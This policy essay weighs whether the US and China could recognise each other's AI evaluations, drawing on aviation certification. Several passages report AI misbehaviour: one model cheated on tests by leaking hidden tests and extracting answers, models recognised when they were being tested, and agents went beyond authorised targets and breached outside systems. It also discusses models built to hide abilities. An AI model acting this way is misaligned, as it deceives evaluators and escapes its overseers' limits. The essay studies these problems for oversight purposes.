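ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score by rerunning it with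 retained reasoning and condensed conversations, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

A government worried about dangerous capabilities should care more about the higher figure, since an attacker would use whichever harness works best. But an evaluator may need the developer's help to use the best harness. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex harness and access to the model's unedited reasoning. A Chinese evaluator would be unlikely to get either, so its result for an American model would probably be too low, however competent its staff.

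The harness does not always matter this much. In the hacking exercise, the institutes removed the agents' Python tool or their command-line tool, and success rates fell only slightly because the agents found simple workarounds. Two alternative prompts made no significant difference, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case because its games are long and reward good memory. But the models in the hacking exercise were also much weaker than Astra, and an evaluator can't know how sensitive a new model will be to the harness until it has tried several.

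Elicitation can also push a score too high if evaluators adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report, because the prompts then fit those particular tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to tune on one part of the tasks and keep the rest for the final score. Another government could detect overfitting or too little effort only from records of what the evaluators had tried, because neither is visible in the score.

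### Which attempts count as successes

Two evaluators could use the same model and harness, watch the same runs and still report very different results, because they count successes differently. In June 2026, for example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

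The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
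|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The three estimates come from the same data, but the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators who both count cheating as failure could still get different results.

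The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how much work a model can do for it should count cheating as failure. If a model breaks into its own test environment, a government worried about cyberattacks might reasonably count that as evidence of the skill it fears. Both choices are defensible, so a threshold is incomplete without a rule for such cases.

The number of attempts an evaluator allows also affects the score. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, its average score is 20 percent. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved after one success, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The 20 percent score is the better guide to reliability, while the 89 percent score is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

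Although its own measurement of Sol had failed, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A safety conclusion can therefore be sounder than the evaluator's own test result, but then another evaluator can't confirm it by repeating the test. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. It says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

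### Tests that a model can recognize

Testers usually expose a faulty result by repeating the test, but this doesn't work well if the model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its evaluation environment. In the fraud exercise, an agent that had to invent an identity and apply for an American Social Security number did so while describing the task as an exercise. The markers found at least two English transcripts for one model and five for the other in which the agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated.

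If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, American and Chinese evaluators could agree and both be wrong. If one of them then builds a more realistic test and sees worse behavior, its result will look like an outlier, and the model's home government will have an easy excuse to reject it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any sign in a transcript that the model suspects a test, but warns that a model may suspect one without saying so. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure unstated suspicion.

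Safeguards are easier to deal with, because an evaluator can state whether they were on. In a capability test, a refusal looks like a failure. If a model can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of the ones it can solve, an evaluator using the public version will get a score of 30 percent, and an evaluator using a special version that doesn't refuse will get 60 percent. Both scores are correct, because the first evaluator measured the public product and the second measured what someone could do with the model after getting around its safeguards.

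Developers' own comparisons need the same care. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0 percent. A foreign evaluator would need to know whether Astra was also tested without those safeguards. If it had them on, they might explain much of the difference, rather than the model itself.

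Governments also have unequal access to AI models. CAISI often gets versions of American models with reduced safeguards, but a Chinese evaluator would normally have access only to the public versions and might get little more than refusals.

### Whether it is still the same model

A type certificate covers a fixed design, but a developer can change a model without changing its name. A company hosting the model may also store its weights at lower precision to save money, limit the length of its input, or introduce a software fault. NAAIMES warns that different providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. It tells evaluators to record the version and provider, and to compare early results with the developer's published scores. That comparison helps catch a faulty copy, but it makes evaluators less independent, since they are more likely to look for errors when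 their results differ from the developer's than when they match.

METR has sorted model updates much as aviation regulators sort design changes into minor and significant ones. It had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. It then treated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk incremental improvement, with no critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or the resources available to it.

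This saves a lot of work, and without it an evaluator could hardly keep up with frequent releases. But usually only the developer knows a model's architecture and training. If the Chinese government accepted METR's classification, it would therefore be relying on an American evaluator that was relying on OpenAI. The CAAC was in a similar position with the 737 MAX, when the FAA did not fully understand how MCAS had changed.

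A small update meant only to improve a model's Farsi could also reverse a safety finding. In the fraud exercise, the Canadian institute found that one model passed more of the data-leak tests in Farsi than in English. The team thought the model was probably worse at following malicious instructions planted in Farsi text, rather than more careful in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

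With an open-weight model, evaluators in Maryland and Shanghai can be sure they are testing the same thing, because anyone can check that two copies of the weights are identical. After release, however, anyone can fine-tune a copy (train it further for a particular purpose), which may remove its safeguards. A finding that the model refuses dangerous requests therefore covers only the original, but a finding that it can carry out an attack also sets a minimum for what modified versions might do.

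Capability findings can go out of date even if the weights don't change. OpenAI tripled Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings outside the model. A regulator can ask a manufacturer to report every design change, but no one could report every improvement that users make to their harnesses.

### Which results travel best

Another government can most easily accept results from open-weight models on tasks whose answers software can check. It can rerun a sample of the tasks, read the logs and check whether the evaluator's software marked the answers correctly. The pilot's math test used such tasks, and the institutes found the cause of most of their disagreement within weeks. Chinese evaluators could run these checks without joining the network. The hacking exercise, for example, used code that CAISI had published and that anyone can download.

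The weakness of this approach is that models may have seen public tasks in training. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, but that makes a test harder for a foreign evaluator to repeat. Governments also have security reasons to keep tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons secret.

Judgments about harmful content and behavior are harder to transfer between evaluators, because they depend more on who is grading and in what setting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, notes that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. Model rankings can be just as unstable. *Global MMLU*, a study of a general knowledge benchmark across 42 languages, found that the order of models changed when the researchers counted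 only culturally sensitive questions.

A model's success at a task is stronger evidence of what it can do than its failure. If an American evaluator shows that a Chinese model broke into a practice network unaided, and the transcript confirms that it did not cheat, Beijing can accept the result without trusting the evaluator's skill. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the harness, prompts and safeguards used in the test, so the importing government has to trust that the evaluator tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

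A score far below the threshold gives some reassurance, but a different harness can push the score above it. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. An evaluator using only that harness would have placed it well below a 50 percent threshold, while one using OpenAI's harness would have reported 98 percent. A finding that a model is not dangerous carries more weight if the evaluator has tried several harnesses, including the developer's own, and recorded the results from each.

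This complicates recognition, because a government most wants a negative finding from a foreign evaluator, either that a model is too weak to be dangerous or that it is safe enough to release. Aviation regulators also certify that something dangerous will not happen, but their standards specify which loads and failures to test. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable list of the harnesses and prompts an attacker might use.

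The two countries also differ in how well they could check each other's results. The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs private. The US could therefore check much of what China reported about Chinese models, but China would have to take most American findings about American models on trust.

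## What a recognition agreement for model evaluations would contain

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI based on the US–China aviation agreement, but the texts that the FAA and CAAC use contain most of the parts that a recognition agreement for model evaluations would need. The terms below illustrate how those parts might fit together, and neither government has proposed them.

### The nearest proposals

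The existing proposals differ mainly in whether one country would accept another's whole legal system, its testing bodies or individual results.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, instead of companies or AI projects, by checking whether their rules meet shared standards. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of specialized chips to those countries. The plan borrows partly from ICAO. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries could start it. Like the FAA and CAAC, members would rely on another country's regulatory system only after the whole system had been assessed, but a third body would do the assessment.

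*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing recognition of results. It suggests that the European Union's AI Office and the British AI Security Institute could "mutually recognise evaluation results" and agree on how to accredit the people who develop evaluations. But it would keep separate the tests that need sensitive information or deep access to a model, and those are the tests that matter most between the United States and China.

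*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes relying on certifiers. International accreditation networks already let countries recognize each other's certificates, and the paper would extend these networks to AI. This could work for checks against a published standard, but no such standard exists yet for dangerous capabilities.

Proposals for the United States and China are more modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries share their evaluations and safeguards for specific risks without bargaining over them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants a reciprocal exchange on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange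 best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Exchanging methods does not commit either government to accept the other's evaluation results.

### A framework and two named agencies

The 2005 Agreement could serve almost unchanged as the framework. It has five short articles and requires the regulators to assess each other before they accept anything. An AI version could list the risk areas, name the agencies, and settle disagreements by consultation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that binding US–China agreements with real force are "probably not possible right now," so a text that commits governments to little has an advantage.

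Under Article I of the aviation agreement, the governments facilitate acceptance of each other's approvals. Neither country approves AI models for dangerous capabilities, so an AI agreement could cover only findings, such as whether a model can break into a specified kind of network without human help. It would probably also exclude models built for armies and intelligence agencies, as Trager and colleagues do. The 2017 Procedures similarly leave out most products intended only for government use (3.1.2). Neither government would sign without this exclusion, although the excluded models may be the ones each fears most.

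AI has no counterpart to the Chicago Convention, which gave both aviation regulators a set of minimum standards before they began negotiating. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction addresses the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else. An evaluator cannot judge whether a model complies from a shared list of topics, so Washington and Beijing would have to write the thresholds themselves and show them to each other.

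The 2005 agreement named the responsible agencies in one paragraph (Article I.B), and the heads of the two aviation agencies that would carry it out signed it. An AI agreement has no obvious signatories. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with a role, including CAISI, the NSA and the State Department, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. In China, authority is spread among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others, and no specialized center has a mandate like CAISI's, according to Lee and Hedlin's Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

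Each government could instead name a lead agency to sign the agreement and a separate tester for each risk area. The aviation regulators already accept findings by the other side's delegates (1.3.3). To test for cyberattack risks, Washington would have to choose between CAISI and the NSA. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American spy agency's assurances about hacking tools, so CAISI is the more plausible tester despite its weak legal position. The Cyberspace Administration could be China's lead agency, but it would need a technical institute to run the tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most relevant work, but the Americans would probably prefer an institute that does not build models.

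### One risk area at a time

Article III allows the regulators to accept findings in one field without accepting them in the others, which would suit AI well. The governments could leave out political content, where a pass in one country may count as a defect in the other. They could add biological risks much later, if at all, because those tests are secret.

Cyberattacks are a natural starting point because evaluators in both countries already test for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model also prompted officials to discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel. But good test tasks are useful to attackers.

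The agreement could start more narrowly, with tests of whether an AI agent stays within the limits its operator sets. The evaluator gives the agent a task that it cannot finish by legitimate means and records whether it breaks into a system to finish it. Attackers would learn little if these tasks were published, although a model might behave better if it recognized the test.

### Assessing the testers

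The FAA judged the CAAC by watching it certify an aircraft. A government assessing the other country's AI testers would have less to observe, since neither country's testers apply a legal requirement to dangerous capabilities. But the two governments could check each other's testers more directly than aviation regulators can.

Both testers could examine the same open-weight model without seeing each other's results, then compare their scores and records. They could also use a model deliberately trained to hide an ability until it receives a password. A capable tester should bring out at least some of that ability without the password. An AI laboratory can make such a model cheaply, whereas no aviation regulator would build a flawed airliner to test its counterpart. The exercise would measure the testers' effort and skill, which a government most needs to know about before it accepts a finding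 that a model is not dangerous.

In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to models and transfer expert staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The United States and China are unlikely to post staff to each other's institutes, but a short visit to watch a test of an open-weight model would be easier to arrange and would reveal fewer secrets.

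### Grades of reliance

In aviation, the level of review depends on how new a design is and how much experience the importing regulator has. For AI, it would also depend on whether the receiving government can obtain the model and whether the finding is a warning or a reassurance.

| Grade | Possible AI case | What the receiving government does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A small update to a model that an existing finding covers | Records the notice |
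| Streamlined validation | A finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold, with complete records | Checks that the file is complete and issues its own finding |
| Limited technical validation | A score near the threshold, a new testing method, or signs that the model recognized the test | Reads the records or repeats the tests on that subject |
| Full technical validation | The first finding in a risk area, or the first model from a new developer | Repeats any test it chooses |

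The highest grade requires the developer's cooperation if the model's weights are private. Boeing opens its files to Chinese engineers because it wants to sell aircraft in China. An American AI company that sells nothing there has no such reason to let Chinese evaluators examine its model.

The agreement would keep the confidence-building list and add entries about independence. The aviation lists cover only technical subjects (3.5.3.3(o)), so a regulator cannot list a doubt about the other's independence, which might be the main doubt on both sides in AI. The governments could allow entries such as "the tester also develops models" and specify what evidence would remove them.

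Removing an entry would be harder for the United States than for China. As in aviation, the side that wants an entry removed would have to show that the other has found few gaps in its work. CAISI can test China's open-weight models itself, but Chinese evaluators cannot check a finding about a private American model. CAISI could build its record on American models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama, and Beijing could then decide whether to trust its work on private ones. Extending that trust would be risky, because the private models are usually stronger and harder to test.

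### After a government accepts a finding

The two governments have already agreed to create a channel for notices about AI incidents, though they have no recognition agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. According to Lee and Hedlin, no US federal law specifically requires such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese team, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

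Aviation notices go to the regulator that has accepted the aircraft. An AI agent can do damage in a country that never accepted the model, as happened in Australia when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. So the duty to notify would have to cover any affected country. It could cover accidents but not deliberate attacks, since a government would not report its own attacks. An incident that contradicted an evaluator's finding should also suspend recognition of that finding until the evaluator explained the discrepancy.

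Each government would keep the final say on which models its own people may use, as each aviation regulator does for its own fleet (4.1.2). Beijing could accept that a model is poor at hacking and still ban it for its political answers. Given the long wait to return the 737 MAX to service in China, the governments might require each other to state the type of reason for a ban, such as security or content, without disclosing the evidence. A ban on a private model can work much like a grounding, because the developer can cut off access. With an open-weight model, a government can forbid companies to host it but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

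Desk audits of past approvals (1.6.2.1) would suit AI evaluations, because evaluators can keep a complete record of every run. Suppose a report covers 600 runs and the evaluator marked one in ten of them wrongly. An auditor who reads 30 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one error. If the evaluator marked only one in 50 wrongly, the chance falls to about 45 percent. Auditors would not catch runs that the evaluator left out, so the two sides should exchange test plans, including the number of runs, before testing starts.

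The aviation regulators also agreed to sample each other's oversight of factories (1.6.2.4). The AI equivalent would be to check that the model a company offers is the one the evaluator tested. This is easy for an open-weight model, but for a private one the foreign government would have to trust the developer.

Sixty days' notice would work as an exit clause, but aviation's protection for earlier work (1.12.2) would need a time limit, because a model may become more dangerous after its evaluation if someone builds a better harness for it. Each finding could expire after, say, six months, whether or not the agreement was still in force. The duty to protect the other side's test tasks would have to continue after either government left the agreement.

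### An American cyber finding in Beijing

Suppose the two governments have agreed on 60 practice networks and a danger threshold of 30. An American company builds a model and keeps the weights private. CAISI tests the model with its safeguards off and sends the result to the Cyberspace Administration.

Under the aviation rules, the process would probably stop here, because the FAA and CAAC do not normally validate a foreign product without "demonstrated market interest" (2.1.2). Applicants must supply information about that interest (3.5.1.2(r)), and if nobody plans to sell the model in China, there is none to demonstrate. The AI agreement would have to accept a security interest instead, since the Chinese government would want to know whether someone could use the model to attack Chinese hospitals or power companies.

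If the model broke into 39 networks, CAISI would report that it had crossed the threshold. The Cyberspace Administration could immediately warn network operators and speed up repairs to known flaws, without needing much trust in CAISI. Washington might exaggerate an American model's abilities in order to deter an opponent, but if a Chinese official wrongly believed the report, the main result would be extra security work.

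A finding that the model broke into only 18 networks would reassure Beijing. If Beijing relied on it and took fewer precautions, a mistake in the finding could leave Chinese networks exposed. American intelligence agencies might benefit from that mistake, so Beijing would have to doubt the finding even if CAISI was honest. By contrast, the FAA gains nothing if a Boeing crashes in China, so both aviation regulators want the same thing from a certificate.

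The United States could ease that doubt only by sharing the information and access it most wants to protect. The full transcripts may show working attack methods, and access to the model without safeguards would give China the capability itself. If a threshold were classified, CAISI could not tell a foreign government that a model had crossed it, so the two sides would need a separate threshold that both could read.

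Beijing would therefore probably act on warnings but not rely on reassurances. In aviation terms, CAISI would be sending something like an airworthiness directive for a product with no Chinese type certificate.

### A Chinese open-weight model in Washington

Now suppose a Chinese company is about to publish a model's weights. A Chinese tester finds that the model breaks into 18 of the same 60 networks and sends the result to CAISI.

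Once the weights are public, CAISI can check most of this itself. It can download the model, confirm that the files match and test it on 15 of the networks with its own harness. If the model did about as well as in the Chinese report, CAISI might accept the rest of the results, but this would save it only some computing and staff time. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. American officials would also put little trust in the Chinese reassurance until CAISI had done its own work.

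The Chinese finding would be much more useful if it arrived before publication, because nobody can take back published weights. Concurrent certification in aviation offers a partial model. A Chinese tester could give CAISI two weeks' warning that a model had crossed the threshold, so that American companies could fix the flaws it exploits. But Beijing would be telling a rival about its strongest models before the public knew of them, and might fear that Washington would respond with new restrictions. It would almost certainly want the same notice about American models.

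Another complication is that an American company can take the Chinese weights, train them further on hacking tasks and sell the result under its own name. The 2017 Procedures cover a similar case, in which one country designs an aircraft and the other builds it. They require the regulators to write a management plan that divides responsibility for keeping the aircraft safe (2.2.2.2). For AI, an American evaluator should test the modified version, though the original Chinese finding would still be useful as a minimum.

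### Whether trade supplies the motive

The aviation agreement came about because Boeing wanted Chinese customers, Chinese airlines wanted aircraft, and Chinese manufacturers hoped to sell abroad. These companies therefore had a reason to pay for tests and open their files to foreign engineers.

The same motive is almost absent from AI trade between the two countries. The leading American developers generally do not offer their models in mainland China, and a favorable cyber finding would not get them through China's registration test, which mainly concerns content. Chinese open-weight models reach American users without any approval, so an American certificate would not make them easier to obtain. Tsinghua CISS, a research center on international security at Tsinghua University, reports that one of these models, from Z.ai, helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems.

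Avoiding duplicate tests is a weaker motive for recognition than it was in aviation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that AI companies will prefer institutes to harmonize their methods rather than put them through many evaluations that yield the same evidence. That makes sense for a company dealing with the American and British institutes, but it gives an American company little reason to support recognition in China, where no institute is testing its models before release.

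Buyers in third countries could give developers a stronger commercial reason to seek recognition. A bank in Indonesia or Brazil choosing between American and Chinese models might prefer one with findings that both governments accept. Developers could then want recognition for the same reason that Comac wants a European certificate for the C919. So far, though, few buyers appear to demand such findings.

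Governments could also create a trade motive by restricting imports and access to chips, as Trager and colleagues propose. Chips might well interest Beijing, whose delegation at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. But Washington restricts chips largely to stay ahead and to limit China's military, and a good test report would remove neither reason. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap."

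That leaves fear as the main motive. Shared alarm over Mythos helped restart talks when trade had not, and it gives each government a reason to want early warnings but little reason to accept the other's word that a model is harmless.

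## Whether recognition is more realistic than joint testing

Fear of a dangerous model could lead the two governments to accept each other's findings or to test models together. How hard joint testing would be depends mostly on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, Chinese and American teams can each run a copy at home and compare results. If not, one team has to work through the company in the other country that holds the weights, with that company's permission.

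### Five questions about each arrangement

| Question | Recognition | Joint testing |
|---|---|---|
| What must each side reveal? | Its thresholds, its findings and enough records for an audit | Some of its test tasks, plus access to the model if the weights are private |
| What must it trust? | The other tester's honesty, skill and independence | That the other side supplied the real model |
| What law does it need? | A rule that gives a foreign finding some effect | Almost none for a public model; consent and probably a license for a private one |
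| How soon could it start? | After years of building a record | Within months for a public model |
| How could a side cheat? | By testing weakly or leaving out runs | By training the model on shared tasks or supplying a weaker version |

Neither arrangement requires a company to hand over its weights. Even in a joint test of a private model, the foreign team could send tasks over the internet while the developer kept the weights on its own servers. But a model's answers are also valuable, because other companies can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AI talks, reports that three American bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation in September 2026. A few hundred test runs are probably far too few to copy a frontier model, but in a joint test an American company would still be giving Chinese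 testers a supervised form of the access that Chinese companies are accused of abusing.

Recognition keeps test tasks secret more easily than joint testing does. An American evaluator can measure hacking skill with tasks it never shows to anyone, as long as the Chinese threshold describes the skill in terms both sides understand. Joint testers must share at least some tasks, and once both teams know a task, developers in either country might train on it.

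Dangerous test results reach the other country under both recognition and joint testing. Under recognition, the home government learns of them first and can delay or soften its report, whereas in a joint test of a public model both teams see the results in their own logs.

The difference in trust is large, and a little arithmetic shows where it matters. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30 percent chance that a new American model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and they expect an honest evaluator to be right 90 percent of the time. If they fully trusted the American evaluator, a report that the model was harmless would cut their estimate to about 5 percent. Now suppose they see a 40 percent chance that the evaluator would call any American model harmless, whatever the tests showed. The same report then lowers their estimate only to about 17 percent:

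0.3 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) / [0.3 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) + 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4)] ≈ 0.17

A report that the model was dangerous would raise officials' estimate to 79 percent in both cases, because an evaluator that always reassures never sends such a report. Distrust therefore makes reassurances much less informative but does not weaken warnings, unless officials suspect the evaluator of exaggerating the danger.

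Joint testing lets each team observe much of what it would have to take on trust under mutual recognition. If the model is public, the teams only have to confirm that their copies match, but if it is private, they must still trust the developer to have supplied the version it uses or sells.

Recognition also lacks a legal basis, since neither country has a requirement on dangerous AI capabilities that a foreign finding could satisfy. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The American side may soon have audit reports to offer, but they will not be government findings, because the companies will choose and hire the auditors under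 a voluntary accord.

A joint test of a published model with published tasks needs little new law, because US export controls generally do not cover published software. But the Commerce Department, which stopped foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, would probably want a say before employees of the Chinese state tested a private American model.

The quickest way to cheat under recognition is to test with a poor harness, which lowers the score without falsifying any records. Joint testing mostly prevents this because the foreign team runs the model itself. However, a developer who knew the shared tasks could train its model to fail them. Each team could guard against this by adding private tasks of similar difficulty. If a model solved 60 percent of the private tasks but only 10 percent of the shared ones, that would suggest it had been trained to fail.

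Joint testers would also have a reason to hide their skill, because the exercise shows a rival how well they can bring out a model's abilities. Each side might withhold its best harness, and the joint test would then underrate both teams. Under either arrangement, a government could keep its strongest models out of the program.

### What speaks for each

Recognition keeps foreign testers away from the model, which matters most to companies and security agencies. Each side also keeps its own methods, so American evaluators would not have to defend their choice of test harness to Chinese engineers, and Chinese evaluators would not have to explain which tasks their government considers sensitive. Recognition could also cover many more models, since neither country could assemble a joint team for every release.

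These advantages come from not examining the other side's work, and they matter most when a government already has reason to think that work is sound. Without such a reason, the government would be accepting reassurances to which its own officials give little weight.

Joint testing can start before either side trusts the other, and it produces evidence about the testers even when their scores differ, as they did in the 2024 pilot. If CAISI and a Chinese institute compared logs in the same way on a DeepSeek model, each would learn how much effort the other puts into testing, how complete its records are and whether it admits mistakes.

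Joint testing with a Chinese partner would tell CAISI little new about DeepSeek's models, which it can already test alone. CAISI would learn about the Chinese evaluator, but this is worth knowing only if Washington might one day rely on that evaluator or needs to settle a dispute with it. Such a dispute could easily arise over CAISI's 2025 findings on DeepSeek's safeguards. Beijing can dismiss them as propaganda, but it would find that harder if its own engineers had obtained the same results.

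The easy version of joint testing also depends on the leading Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, both countries' strongest models would be private, and this version would cover only weaker ones.

### Observation came first in aviation

The history of the 2017 Procedures supports joint testing as the first step, with some qualifications. In the 1980s, FAA staff inspected the MD-80s built in Shanghai. Under the 2017 Procedures, the FAA leaves that job to the CAAC when a Chinese company builds an American-designed aircraft under a Chinese production certificate. The FAA explained in 2018 that the CAAC is "entirely and solely responsible" for issuing and overseeing that certificate.

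But observation did not lead smoothly to recognition. The FAA signed the procedures without having endorsed the CAAC's work on the ARJ21, because it could review the first Chinese product of each kind in full. Two governments could likewise recognize each other's AI evaluations without a formal period of observation if each could repeat the other's first findings. They can't do this with private models, which are the ones that matter most, so for those models they would need a period of observation.

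In aviation, the CAAC was also willing to learn from the FAA, because it wanted American expertise and access to a market. Chinese AI institutes want neither badly enough to accept that role, and CAISI would hardly accept it either. In AI, each side would therefore have to observe the other's work from the start. A one-sided review of a Chinese AI institute would immediately draw the same complaints of political stalling as the FAA's work on the ARJ21.

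A joint exercise on a public model avoids some of this, since both teams run the same test and can exchange their results at the same time. But if one team missed an ability that the other found easily, its government might be embarrassed and prefer not to hold a second exercise.

### How governments recognize security certificates

Mutual recognition already exists for security evaluations of IT products, which are closer to AI than aircraft are. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A vendor states what its product is meant to protect and against whom, a licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a national certification body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a vendor with a Canadian certificate does not have to repeat the evaluation for Japan.

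The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany signed the first version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in 1998, and about 30 governments now belong. Some issue certificates, while others only accept them. Members do not have to be on good terms, as India and Pakistan both belong. China has adopted the same criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, but sharing a standard was evidently not enough to bring it into the arrangement.

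The criteria set out seven assurance levels, which measure how deeply the evaluators looked, not how secure the product is. Members used to recognize certificates up to level 4, the lowest level at which evaluators study source code. In 2014, partly because laboratories had not produced comparable results at higher levels, members lowered the general limit to level 2, with an optional check on how the vendor handles newly found flaws. They still recognize work up to level 4 if it follows a detailed profile that an international group of experts has written for that type of product. A smaller group of European countries agreed separately to recognize higher levels, mainly for smart cards and similar devices.

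The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers security certificates for IT products. Its member governments had a published standard, licensed laboratories and 16 years of experience, and they still reduced the depth of evaluation they would accept from each other, generally to level 2. They accepted deeper evaluations only where they had written the tests together or already trusted each other unusually well. A finding that a frontier model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack would need far more depth than level 2, because it rests on expert effort and long transcripts. The arrangement also lets members refuse a certificate when the product will protect classified information, so recognition can be withheld where security matters most.

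The arrangement follows the same order as aviation. Experts from existing members watch a country's certification body at work on real products before the country can issue certificates that others accept. Both fields call this shadow certification.

The NSA runs the American certification body, which American allies accept but Beijing almost certainly would not. In 2008 China announced its own compulsory certification for 13 kinds of information security product, and foreign governments objected that vendors might have to show their source code to Chinese laboratories. China later limited the rule to government purchases, according to the US Trade Representative's reports to Congress at the time. American AI companies would probably object even more strongly to showing a model's internal workings.

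### Joint tests between allies

The American and British institutes announced a partnership on April 1, 2024, and published their first joint evaluation less than eight months later. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a second in December covered OpenAI's o1. Both developers gave the institutes access before release, and each institute largely ran its own tests in areas such as hacking and biology. In 2026 their joint work extended to a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

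Neither institute appears to have promised in that time to accept the other's findings in place of its own tests, partly because neither issues approvals and so has little use for such a promise. But the two countries are close allies with a common language and willing developers, and they began with joint testing. It would be surprising if Washington and Beijing managed recognition before joint testing.

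### The talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officials have started to discuss AI, though apparently not mutual recognition of evaluations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, 2026, agreed to continue talks on AI safety, and proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Delegations had already discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024, outside the trade talks.

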